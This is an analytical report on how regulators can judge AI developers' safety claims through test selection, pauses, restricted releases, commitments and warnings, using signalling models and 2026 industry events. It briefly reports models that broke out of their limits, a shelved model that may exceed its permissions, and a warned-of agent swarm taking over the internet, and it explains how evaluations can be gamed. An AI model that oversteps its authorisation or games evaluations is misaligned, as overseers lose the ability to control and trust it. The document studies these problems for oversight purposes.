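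To see what a company could gain, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the gap, but a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from chance every time. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them.

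Many of the researchers, including the lead authors, work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. They couldn't see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they don't know how much Meta gained. Their simulations don't settle this, since they give a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The leaderboard also measures which answers users like, not how safe a model is. Still, the experiment with identical copies is convincing evidence that selection can raise a score without any change in the model, and this effect isn't specific to popularity scores.

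### How these choices arise in AI testing

Weak elicitation is probably the easiest way for a developer to make a test lenient. The developer might catch 95% of hazardous models by giving skilled testers a month and good tools. But if the regulator accepts a test that catches 74%, the developer has no reason to pay for the more thorough one, and more testing after a pass could only hurt it. It can then truthfully report that it tested for a dangerous capability and did not find it.

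A developer can also set the threshold after seeing the results. Suppose a model scores 55 on a test of hacking skill and the developer then decides that only scores above 60 are dangerous. If developers always put the threshold just above the score, every model passes, and a pass leaves the regulator's estimate at 0.30, where it started. A developer can have a good reason to move a threshold, such as discovering that the questions mostly measure textbook knowledge, and can then publish the old threshold next to the new one.

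A developer may release a different version of a model from the one it tested. Developers often test an earlier checkpoint, a version saved partway through training, because testing takes time and training continues. The released version may be more capable, or more likely to recognise a test. Singh and colleagues found a related problem on Chatbot Arena, where nothing guarantees that the version on the leaderboard is the one the public can use.

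A developer can also be selective about comparisons. It might report that its new model gives attackers no significant help beyond what an older model gives. This is not very reassuring if the older model was dangerous too, or if the developer tried several comparison models and reported the most flattering one. Small increases also add up. If each release is 5 percentage points better than the last at helping with an attack, six releases add 30 points, although no single report shows a rise of more than 5.

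Developers can also fit the model to the test. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer that knows which kinds of task an evaluator will use. The developer can train for those kinds of task and neglect everything else, without cheating by training on the actual questions. If a safety benchmark contains only English requests, for example, a developer might train its model to refuse dangerous requests in English and put less effort into other languages. The model's high score would be accurate, but users who write in Hindi or Arabic could still get dangerous answers.

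Truong and colleagues prove that if a fixed, published set of tasks leaves out anything that might matter, the evaluator cannot guarantee that the developer will build the model that is best for society. They used a mathematical model and a simulation based on scores from a standard question set, so their results show developers' incentives but not how developers have actually behaved.

### Telling intent from ordinary error

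All of these things can happen without any intent to mislead. Testers run out of time, and engineers fix a fault after the safety tests finish. Singh and colleagues note that a company often reaches the end of development with several good candidates and has to choose one.

Even careful people can select results without noticing. When a model unexpectedly fails a test, an engineer will naturally check whether the test was broken and perhaps run another, but nobody checks when the model passes. If every model that fails gets a second, independent test and the developer reports only the latest result, 64% of hazardous models end up with a pass, the same share as when a developer deliberately runs two tests and hides the worse result.

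The developer's intent makes no difference to the regulator's estimate of the hazard. If the developer reran its failed tests, a pass is weak evidence whatever the motive was. Intent does matter for judging the company, because an honest mistake calls for better procedures, while deliberately selecting results is a reason to doubt the company's other reports and perhaps to penalise it.

Ordinary mistakes should sometimes make a model look less safe, so if ten departures from a test plan all made it look safer, chance would be a poor explanation. But this would not prove deceit, because an engineer who rechecks only failed tests would produce the same pattern, even without meaning to mislead. Dated records are better evidence of intent, particularly messages showing whether staff knew the result when they changed the test. A regulator would usually need access to the company's files to see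 them.

### What a complete file showed about antidepressants

Nobody outside an AI company can compare its published tests with all the tests it ran. Researchers could make that comparison for antidepressants because drug companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use to support an application to sell a drug. The companies must specify their methods beforehand, report results using those methods and hand over the raw data. The FDA therefore has fairly complete records, including those of trials with unfavorable results.

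Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared this file with the medical journals. They looked at 74 trials of 12 approved drugs, involving 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive and the other 36 negative or questionable. Journals published 37 of the 38 positive trials. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were not published, 11 were published in a form that Turner and colleagues thought conveyed a positive result, and only 3 were published as not positive.

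The journals published 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA judged only 51% of the trials in its file to be positive. The drugs still worked better than a placebo on average, but the published results overstated the size of the effect by 32%. The FDA agreed that 37 of the 48 trials were positive, so a doctor who knew this should have put the chance that a published success was genuine at about 77%.

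An AI developer that moves its threshold can mislead readers much as the articles on the 11 recast trials did. In each trial, the outcome the researchers had planned to measure showed no significant effect, and the article highlighted a different, positive result as if it had been the main one. Nine of the articles omitted the planned result. A reader could have checked every number in them without discovering the problem.

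Even with a complete file of results, Turner and colleagues could not tell who was responsible for the bad ones going unpublished, or whether it was deliberate. Companies and researchers may not have submitted them, or journal editors and reviewers may have rejected them.

The study shows how far selection can distort a literature in a field with expert readers and peer review, though it covers how well drugs work rather than how safe they are and provides no direct evidence about AI companies. System cards don't normally go through a journal's peer review, and an AI developer both runs the tests and publishes the report.

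### Remedies and their limits

The FDA's file suggests a remedy, which is to make developers register their tests in advance. Before testing, a developer would tell the regulator which version of the model it will test, what tools and how much effort it will use, which models it will use for comparison, and what score would count as dangerous. The developer could still change the plan later, but the regulator would see the change.

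Registration seems to have helped with drugs. After the earlier study's drugs reached the market, medical journals made registration a condition of publication, and a 2007 US law made it compulsory for many trials. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals reported 47% of the negative trials accurately, up from 11%, and the exaggeration of the drugs' effect fell by about half. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major role, but lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought much of the improvement anyway. The sample is also small, with only 15 negative trials.

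Eight of those 15 still did not appear accurately. Six never appeared, and a single article combined the other two and highlighted a positive overall result. The researchers had got that result by departing from the original plan for handling patients who dropped out. An AI developer could hide a weakness more simply, by reporting an average. If a safeguard blocks every attack in nine categories and 80% in the tenth, the developer can truthfully report that it blocks 98% on average.

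Enforcement was also weak. By the time of the 2022 study, the US government had failed to collect over $5 billion in fines under the 2007 law.

Registration would probably be harder to enforce for AI than for drug trials. A drug trial can need hundreds of patients, so a company would struggle to run one in secret. An AI developer can run many safety tests on its own computers in an afternoon, look at the results and then register only the tests its model passes. Some of the most useful testing also can't follow a plan, because testers are looking for behaviour nobody has thought of. A sensible rule would let developers do as much unplanned testing as they like but make them label it as such.

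More seriously, registration does not stop a developer from choosing a weak test. It may even help the developer, because Bayesian persuasion depends on committing to a test in advance, which registration ensures. A developer could register the test that 26% of hazardous models pass, run it as planned, report the full result and still have its models released 77.8% of the time. The regulator also needs a say in which test the developer runs, or at least good evidence of what share of hazardous models that test would catch.

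Truong and colleagues propose that the evaluator draw its tasks at random from a private collection. A developer that can't predict the test does best by preparing for everything it thinks might come up, including hazards it knows about but the evaluator may not. But each round of testing reveals some of the tasks, so the developer gradually learns what to expect. Using fewer tasks slows this learning but makes the scores noisier. In their simulation, the evaluator did worst when it revealed many tasks and was slow to correct gaps in its collection. They say many benchmarks operate this way. Private tests also make it harder for the public to check the evaluator.

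Another remedy is for the developer to list every test it ran, which would help even without the results. In the five-test example, where a safe model passes every test, a regulator that saw five tests listed but only one published pass would conclude that the model had failed at least one of the others and was therefore unsafe.

More realistic tests would sometimes flag safe models, so the regulator would have to tolerate some fails on such a list. If each test flags one safe model in ten, about 41% of safe models will fail at least one of five tests. A model that passes four tests and fails one has a 9% chance of being hazardous, compared with 16% for a model that took only one such test and passed. A regulator that punished every fail would turn away many safe models and give developers a reason to shorten their lists.

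Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit how many versions a company can test privately, perhaps to three at a time. The Arena can do this because it runs the contest and sees every entry. But only the developer knows whether it has disclosed all of its internal tests. It is also unclear what counts as one test when a company runs the same questions on hundreds of checkpoints. A rule could cover only the versions that the company seriously considered for release, but the company would decide which those were.

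Readers also often can't tell how a developer got its result, a problem that reporting standards try to address. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, propose a common format that records how each test works, the settings used and who ran it. They applied it to about 100,000 published results, mostly not specific to safety, for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the published results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the wording of the prompt or the limit on answer length. Where a developer and an outsider had reported the same result, the outsiders had provided 16.6% of these settings and the developers none.

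These gaps matter because settings can change scores. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of cases. But 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a result from only one party, so a reader usually has no second score to compare. A completed card would let a regulator see whether a developer had tested with little effort or on an old checkpoint. It would not reveal tests the developer never reported, and Reuel and colleagues leave commitments made before testing to separate registration systems.

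## What do pauses, restricted releases and public commitments reveal?

Regulators can also watch what a developer does. A company that delays a product or turns customers away gives up money, presumably for a reason, which can make the action look more trustworthy than a test the company chose for itself. But regulators learn nothing from an expensive action if every kind of developer would have taken it.

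Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked this out for job applicants. An employer can't tell in advance how productive an applicant will be, so it looks at education. In Spence's example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive group 1 and the more productive group 0.5, counting effort as well as money. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. Getting 1.5 units then raises a worker's pay by 1, which is worthwhile for the more productive workers, whose cost is 0.75, but not for the less productive, whose cost is 1.5. The employer can therefore tell the two groups apart by their education, even though education makes nobody more productive in this example.

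Economists call education in Spence's model a costly signal, meaning an action that informs because it costs one kind of person more than another. Spence's critical assumption is that education costs less for more productive workers. Without this difference, everyone makes the same choice. An outcome is called separating when different kinds of people behave differently, and pooling when they all behave alike. The same situation can sometimes produce either. In a version of the game from the textbook chapter *Signalling*, education again costs able workers less, but there is also a pooling outcome in which nobody gets any education.

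### Which actions separate safe developers from hazardous ones

Suppose favourable treatment from a regulator, such as quick approval, is worth 10 units to any developer. An action then distinguishes safe developers from hazardous ones only if a safe developer would lose less than 10 units by taking it and a hazardous developer would lose more than 10.

A delay that lowers both their payoffs by 6 fails this test, because the regulator learns nothing from it whether or not it rewards delay. If the regulator rewarded delay, both would delay and gain 4 overall, and if 30% of all models are hazardous, 30% of the delayed ones would be too. A regulator that permits release only when the probability of a hazard is at most 10% would then stop rewarding delay, and neither would have a reason to delay.

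Suppose a developer that opens its internal records to inspection gets a benefit of 10, but inspection also brings a loss of 4 if the developer is safe and 13 if it is hazardous. The safe developer agrees because it gains 6 overall, and the hazardous one refuses because it would lose 3.

The difference comes from what inspectors might find. Staff time and the risk to trade secrets could cost both developers 4. If inspectors would also discover a hazardous developer's problem 90% of the time, and it would then lose the favourable treatment, its expected cost is:

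4 + 0.90 × 10 = 13

If inspectors find only half of all hazards, this cost drops to 9, and hazardous developers agree to inspection as well. The regulator could still learn from what the inspectors found, but not from a developer's willingness to let them in. In this example, that willingness is informative only if inspections catch more than 60% of hazards. Inviting a hurried inspection is therefore a weak signal of safety, even if the company hands over a lot of documents.

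Signals can also be wasteful. Any education requirement between 1 and 2 units separates Spence's two groups of workers, but a higher requirement within that range burdens the productive workers more without giving the employer any more information. Regulators should likewise prefer the least demanding action that still deters developers with hazardous models from taking it.

Spence deliberately left reputation out of his model of job-market signalling. Job applicants are numerous and look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, so employers can trust a signal only if less able applicants would find it harder to send. The leading AI companies, however, deal with the same regulators repeatedly. Concern for its reputation may keep such a company honest even when a signal is easy to send, but it also gives a careless company a reason to behave well until the stakes are high enough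 to make deception worthwhile.

### Four ways to pay for a signal

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies this idea to AI companies as well as governments. It describes four types of costly signal, which differ in when the sender pays:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that is expensive to break, such as a promise to test models.
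- Sunk costs are paid at the start, for example by building facilities for testing.
- Instalment costs fall due over time, as with continuing verification of AI systems or records of how data centres use their chips.
- Reducible costs are also paid up front, but the sender can recover some of them later. Investing in models whose workings are easier to interpret is one example.

Regulators can't distinguish careful developers from careless ones just by when they pay for a safety measure. A testing laboratory may cost both the same, and a rich company can build one and then ignore its results. Ongoing verification looks more promising because a developer with something to hide risks discovery at every check.

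CSET's main example from industry is Anthropic's decision to hold back an early version of its chatbot Claude. According to a passage quoted by ConstableJelly (2023), a commenter in an online forum, CSET treated the lost revenue as an instalment cost. CSET thought Anthropic made its commitment to safety more credible by waiting until another company had released a similarly capable product. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* that the company had the model in 2022 and feared that releasing it would start an arms race. He calls the decision "very commercially expensive".

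Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude in 2022 probably did the company considerable commercial harm, given how quickly ChatGPT found users. But the delay is better evidence about the company than about the model, because Amodei's reason for it was how competitors would react, not that Claude was dangerous. A regulator at the time could hardly have distinguished a company holding back a finished chatbot from one that had no chatbot to release. Even now, the main evidence for the motive comes from Anthropic, which benefits from that account.

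CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that not all signals are intentional and that companies may see a signal's costs differently from governments. An official might see a three-month delay as a major sacrifice even though the company had always expected to need the time.

### Three readings of a pause

A pause can mean that the developer is careful, that its model is hazardous, or that the release would have been delayed anyway. The first two can both be true, so a pause may give a regulator reason to think better of the developer and worse of the model.

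In a hypothetical set of 100 models, 30 are hazardous, and careful developers own half of the hazardous models and half of the rest. Careful developers pause 80% of their hazardous models. Of all the other models, 20% are paused for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of computing power.

| Developer and model | Number | Chance of a pause | Pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer, hazardous model | 15 | 80% | 12 |
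| Careless developer, hazardous model | 15 | 20% | 3 |
| Careful developer, safe model | 35 | 20% | 7 |
| Careless developer, safe model | 35 | 20% | 7 |

Of the 29 paused models, 15 are hazardous and 19 have careful developers. A pause raises the probability that the model is hazardous from 30% to 52%, and the probability that its developer is careful from 50% to 66%. If the developer carries on instead, the probability that the model is hazardous falls to 21%, and the probability that the developer is careful falls to 44%. A regulator that punished every company that paused would punish careful developers more often than careless ones.

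Ordinary delays weaken both inferences. If half of the other projects are delayed anyway, a pause raises the probability of a hazard only to 36% and the probability of a careful developer to 54%. A developer whose product is late also loses almost nothing by describing the delay as a safety measure. Announcing a safety pause is then easier for that developer than for a safe developer with a finished product, who would have to give up real sales.

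A developer that says what must change before it ends a pause, and later shows that the change was made, gives the regulator something to check. A company that pauses before outsiders know of a problem also gives up the chance to continue unnoticed, which a careless company would have taken. How a pause ends can be harder to interpret. Ending one when a rival releases a similar model looks like a response to commercial pressure, but it also fits Amodei's account of holding Claude back in 2022 to prevent a race, because a delay could no longer do that after a rival's release.

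Developers also need some idea of how the regulator will respond. Job applicants in Spence's model know what wage each level of education will bring, but AI companies have had no such certainty. On 30 June 2026 the US Commerce Department lifted restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two Anthropic models that had raised security concerns. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the administration's approach as volatile. A company that can't tell whether caution will bring quick approval or a new restriction has less reason to make the sacrifice that a signal requires, so the absence of a signal is weaker evidence against the company.

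### The restricted releases of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. DGI's *The Deferral Trap* recounts Anthropic's stated reason, which was that the model was too good at hacking for a broad release to be responsible. Anthropic instead gave selected technology companies access through Project Glasswing, so that they could improve their defences before less responsible developers had similar models.

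By restricting the release, Anthropic gave up public sales of what internal documents described as its most capable model. If the model had been harmless, the company would have lost that revenue for little more than the appearance of caution. The decision is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic believed the hazard was real, though it could have been wrong about how serious the hazard was.

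Restricting the model to selected companies may have cost Anthropic less than it seems. Anthropic might not have had the computing power to serve the public, or the selected companies might have paid enough to make up for some of the lost sales. A regulator could test these two explanations by asking for Anthropic's computing capacity and revenue figures. Exclusive access might also have been good publicity, a suspicion that applies even more to spoken warnings. Regulators can also learn little from the restriction about how carefully Anthropic used the model internally.

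OpenAI took a narrower step with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, releasing the model publicly in a version that refuses advanced requests about hacking. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. OpenAI restricted access because Astra was its first model to cross the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its safety framework.

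OpenAI could still sell Astra for everything else, so it probably gave up much less than Anthropic had. It lost some business from security professionals, who might go to a rival. The restriction could be a response to a real hazard, a precaution against being blamed for an attack, or both. It could also be partly a way to create a premium product, since OpenAI planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak. Regulators may learn more from the classification itself, because telling them that a model has crossed the company's own danger threshold invites restrictions that a quieter company might avoid.

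### The training pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted some training in August 2026. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, and according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) reported that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

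These pauses came after the companies' models broke out of their limits, and the companies described the pauses as time to improve safeguards. The companies probably lost research time in a very competitive industry. A partial pause loses less time because a company can move its chips and staff to other work.

The timing of these pauses makes them weaker evidence of care. By August, outsiders knew about the Hugging Face attack, so even a careless company might have paused for fear of an investigation. A company with no concern for the public would also want to stop its own models from damaging its systems. OpenAI's earlier decision to withdraw its long-running model from staff is better evidence because, by the company's account, it acted before any outside pressure. The August pauses still suggest that both companies thought their existing safeguards were inadequate. However, halting evaluations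 may delay results that a regulator needs.

Later in September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation. OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell and later published a system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, so it may have lost only the extra revenue from an upgrade.

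OpenAI's stated safety reason for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra is fairly believable as bad news about the model, because giving it meant admitting to customers and regulators that the company had trained a model that may exceed its permissions. If Astra was simply a disappointing product, as a sceptic could argue, OpenAI could have said that it needed more work. The stated reason is also favourable evidence about the company, though less so if OpenAI expected regulators to block the release or already had a better model on the way.

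"Didn't quite meet the bar" is still vague because it doesn't specify what the bar was, how far short the model fell or whether OpenAI had raised the bar after the summer's incidents. A regulator would also want to know whether staff kept using the model.

### When a promise is worth something

A developer can also promise to pause if its model becomes too dangerous. In principle this is an excellent signal, because a developer with a hazardous model is more likely to have to pause.

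Suppose a pause would cost 20, and the condition that triggers it has an 80% chance of arising for a hazardous developer and a 10% chance for a safe one. A binding promise to pause then has an expected cost of 16 for the hazardous developer and 2 for the safe one. If the regulator's favourable treatment is again worth 10, only the safe developer will make the promise.

Now suppose a developer can drop the promise and lose only 8 in reputation. Neither developer would then choose to pause and lose 20. The expected losses from making the promise fall to 6.4 and 0.8, so both make it and the regulator cannot tell them apart. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) makes the general point that a statement of ethical commitment works as a signal only if it reliably goes together with ethical behaviour.

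Promises can also become less reliable over time. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider whether the United States could reassure rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One difficulty is that a state's gains from breaking a promise may grow to far exceed the damage to its reputation, so an aggressive state could act with restraint until it was strong enough to abandon it. Another is that a state's intentions can change along with its leaders. Both problems seem relevant to companies. If a company would lose 5 by pausing today and 8 through damage to its reputation if it didn't, it will keep a promise to pause. But it may break even a sincere promise once its models earn more and it would lose 20 by pausing.

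### How companies kept their promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, covering matters such as testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what the 16 eventual signatories had done by the end of 2024. It divides the commitments into 30 indicators and gives a company a point for each one that its own public documents showed it had met.

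The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. The average score for that was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

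The missing 47% may include promises that companies kept, because a company got no credit for anything it did without publishing evidence, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. This matters most for security, since a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences to thieves. Some signatories also develop few models of their own and have little to protect. A zero for security might therefore mean that a company's security is poor, that it is secret or that the company has little need for it. A high score doesn't show that the commitments changed a company's behaviour, since it might have done the same things without signing.

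Part of the problem was the commitments themselves, which were often vaguely worded and included no system for monitoring what companies did. The first version applied only to models more powerful than any then released, so a company slightly behind the leaders could sign and have almost nothing to do. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should report what they have done for each commitment, perhaps six months after signing. A deadline would also let regulators infer more from a company's failure to report.

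### Changes that companies did not point out

Companies can also change a promise without drawing attention to it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of 12 developers' safety frameworks that could be found, along with each developer's own account of its changes. Zhu then traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers.

Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose or what would follow. Replacing "must" with "may" would count, for example. Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn of each change. If the company reported that some type of commitment had changed but not how, Zhu counted that as a partial announcement.

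Eight of the pairs came with an account from the company. They contained 392 material changes, of which the accounts left out 118 entirely and partially announced another 134. This gives two versions of what Zhu calls the silent revision rate:

Lenient rate = 118 / 392 ≈ 30%

Strict rate = (118 + 134) / 392 ≈ 64%

Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research previously referred to doubling the pace of 2020–2024. The new version referred only to "historical rates", while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling research access for outsiders and governments. The next version of its framework left this to the company's discretion, and OpenAI did not include the change in its 12-item list of revisions.

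Companies were also less likely to announce weakened commitments than strengthened ones. By the strict measure, 70% of the weakened commitments went unannounced, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. Selective reporting would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove intent. Zhu points out that the people who write these accounts may just be enthusiastic about the new measures.

Across all 12 pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. If the 173 new commitments are included, that share falls to about 48% of all material changes. Neither percentage shows whether a framework became weaker overall, because removing one promise to pause could matter more than adding ten promises to hold meetings.

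Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, which is a weakness because Anthropic, their developer, is one of the companies under study. No human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The models agreed fairly well on which changes the accounts had left out entirely but often disagreed about what counted as a partial announcement, so the lenient rate is more reliable than the strict one.

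Anyone with the old and new texts can compare them, so regulators don't have to rely on a company's summary of the changes. A redline makes this easy by marking every change, though it doesn't show which changes matter. Keeping copies is important because companies sometimes replace a document without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine such cases. Anthropic has also withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate compliance framework, so readers can see its list of changes but can't check the list against them.

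### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to contain the best-known promise to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

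The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The policy explains this as a collective action problem, in which the overall danger depends on every leading developer and no company can achieve the desired result alone. If one developer paused while others carried on, it argues, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

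The company replaced the promise with safety roadmaps, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments, and risk reports every three to six months. It also made some commitments that apply only if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

Anthropic's argument is serious, because a pause by one company might do little good if a less careful rival took its customers. But the argument would justify continuing in almost any race, and each company can make it about the others. It also depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals, which is one of the things a regulator is trying to find out.

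Opinions differ on how much the old promise was worth. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, giving his personal view, notes that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, is harsher. The institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* reports her view that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

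Karnofsky's defence makes the original promise a weaker signal. If Anthropic could always withdraw it when competitors did not follow, regulators should not have treated it as binding when a pause would have hurt the company most. Anthropic also says that the situation it feared, with one company pausing while others pressed ahead, had not yet arisen. It therefore dropped the promise before anyone could see whether it would keep it in that situation.

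Anthropic was open about removing the promise but less so about the rest of the revision. Zhu found 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0, including 56 that weakened, removed or relocated commitments and 4 that strengthened them. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral commitments, but its account left out 27 of the changes. One was the removal of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The company's policy page lists redlines for several smaller revisions but none for version 3.0.

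Six months after dropping the promise, Anthropic paused some of its riskier training anyway. This shows that a company can pause without having promised to, but the pause was partial, lasted a few weeks, and came when Anthropic's main competitor had also interrupted training. It is poor evidence of what Anthropic would do if it had to stop alone for a year. The commitments that depend on competitors' actions may last longer, because keeping them would not put the company at the same disadvantage. But Anthropic has to be confident that its rivals are complying and, like the public, it can't inspect their records. A regulator with access to every company's records could give it that assurance.

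## Can a developer's warnings of danger be believed?

AI companies also warn the public about the dangers of their own technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. A company loses time and perhaps sales when it pauses, but gives up very little by issuing a warning, and outsiders can't easily check a claim about the future. Most such warnings are therefore close to what game theorists call cheap talk.

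A developer might overstate a hazard, even though developers usually want to look safe and their warnings therefore seem credible. A model that frightens governments sounds powerful, which may attract customers and investors. A large company may want safety rules that it can easily afford but that could ruin a small rival. A company that has fallen behind its competitors may want everyone to slow down. A developer may also exaggerate because it is worried and thinks the regulator is too relaxed, which is a more admirable motive but still gives the regulator an inflated estimate.

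### How much cheap talk can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, analyzes how much an informed party can credibly tell someone who wants a slightly different outcome. Suppose a model's hazard can be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and only the developer knows the value. The regulator wants the strictness of its restrictions to equal the hazard. The developer is worried and wants the restrictions to be 0.1 stricter than that.

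If the regulator believed any number it heard, a developer with a hazard of 0.6 would report 0.7. The regulator would learn to subtract 0.1, so the developer would add 0.2, and exact numbers would soon mean nothing. But in this example, the developer can still credibly call its model "safe" or "dangerous" if the cutoff between the two is 0.3.

When the regulator hears "safe", it knows that the hazard is between 0 and 0.3 and sets a strictness of 0.15. When it hears "dangerous", it sets 0.65. A developer with a hazard of exactly 0.3 wants a strictness of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between the two words. Developers with lower hazards prefer 0.15 and those with higher hazards prefer 0.65, so none of them has a reason to lie. Moving the line between "safe" and "dangerous" to 0.5 would not work. The regulator would then set 0.25 or 0.75, and a developer with a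 hazard of 0.45, which wants 0.55, would call its model dangerous even though its hazard is below the line.

If the developer wants restrictions stricter by an amount b, the line t has to satisfy:

t + b = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2]

t = ½ − 2b

For a developer that wants looser restrictions, b is negative and the line moves up.

| What the developer wants | Says "dangerous" when the hazard is above | Average hazard after "dangerous" | Average hazard after "safe" |
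|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions looser by 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Restrictions stricter by 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

A warning from a company that dislikes regulation should therefore worry a regulator more than the same warning from a company that wants more regulation. The second warning is still useful, because the company's choice between two words reduces the regulator's average error from 0.25 to about 0.15.

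The developer can't be any more precise than this, because three credible messages would require a difference of less than 1/12, or about 0.083. At a difference of 0.25 or more, the line reaches the end of the scale, so the developer sends the same message for every hazard and the regulator learns nothing. Even when the difference is small, the regulator learns nothing if it ignores everything it hears, as in the uninformative outcome of Milgrom's persuasion game.

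In practice, the regulator may not know whether a developer wants looser or tighter rules. If it thinks both are equally likely, one possible outcome is that a developer that wants looser rules says "dangerous" when the hazard is above 0.6, while one that wants tighter rules says it when the hazard is above 0.4. The average hazard when a developer says "dangerous" is then 0.74. Much of the argument about AI companies' warnings is in effect about which kind of developer is speaking and how far its wishes are from the public's.

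The developer also suffers when regulators don't believe its warnings. If it could prove the exact hazard, it would on average get restrictions closer to the ones it wants. A sincerely worried developer should therefore welcome ways for others to check its warnings.

### Why rivals may ignore a warning

Developers also warn each other. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, considers two competing labs that each have a private system for detecting serious AI risks. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

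The labs can fall into a "hysteresis trap", the paper's term based on hysteresis, a lag in how something responds to change. Each lab fears losing its position, so it sets too high a risk threshold for acting, and even compelling warnings don't lead to coordinated action. Suppose each lab would start its project at a 20% risk of catastrophe if it knew the other would too, but only at 60% if it had to act alone. If the evidence convinces both that the risk is 40%, neither acts, although each would prefer that both did.

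The other main result is that a lab can undermine trust in its evidence by disclosing it selectively to make a warning look more severe. A warning is most credible when the lab receiving it is close to verifying the evidence. This is plausible because a lab gains little from an exaggeration that a rival will soon expose. If a lab gains 10 from a successful exaggeration and loses 20 if caught, it can expect to gain from exaggerating only when the chance of getting caught is below one in three.

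The warnings that would help a regulator most, about hazards that nobody else has found yet, are also the hardest to believe. A competitor with a similar model may be a few months away from seeing the same danger, but a regulator that trains no models may be much further from seeing it. The paper suggests a partial remedy, a simple procedure for scoring warnings. The procedure is based on a published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) about AI that secretly works against its developers.

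*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) helps explain why a developer that wants everyone to slow down might exaggerate the danger. In its model, two firms can't sustain a joint slowdown if the risk is too low. At intermediate risk they can, but only if each would quickly discover that the other had sped up. When the risk is high enough, they can sustain one no matter how long that discovery would take. A developer could therefore make an agreement easier to keep by convincing its rival that the risk is higher than it is.

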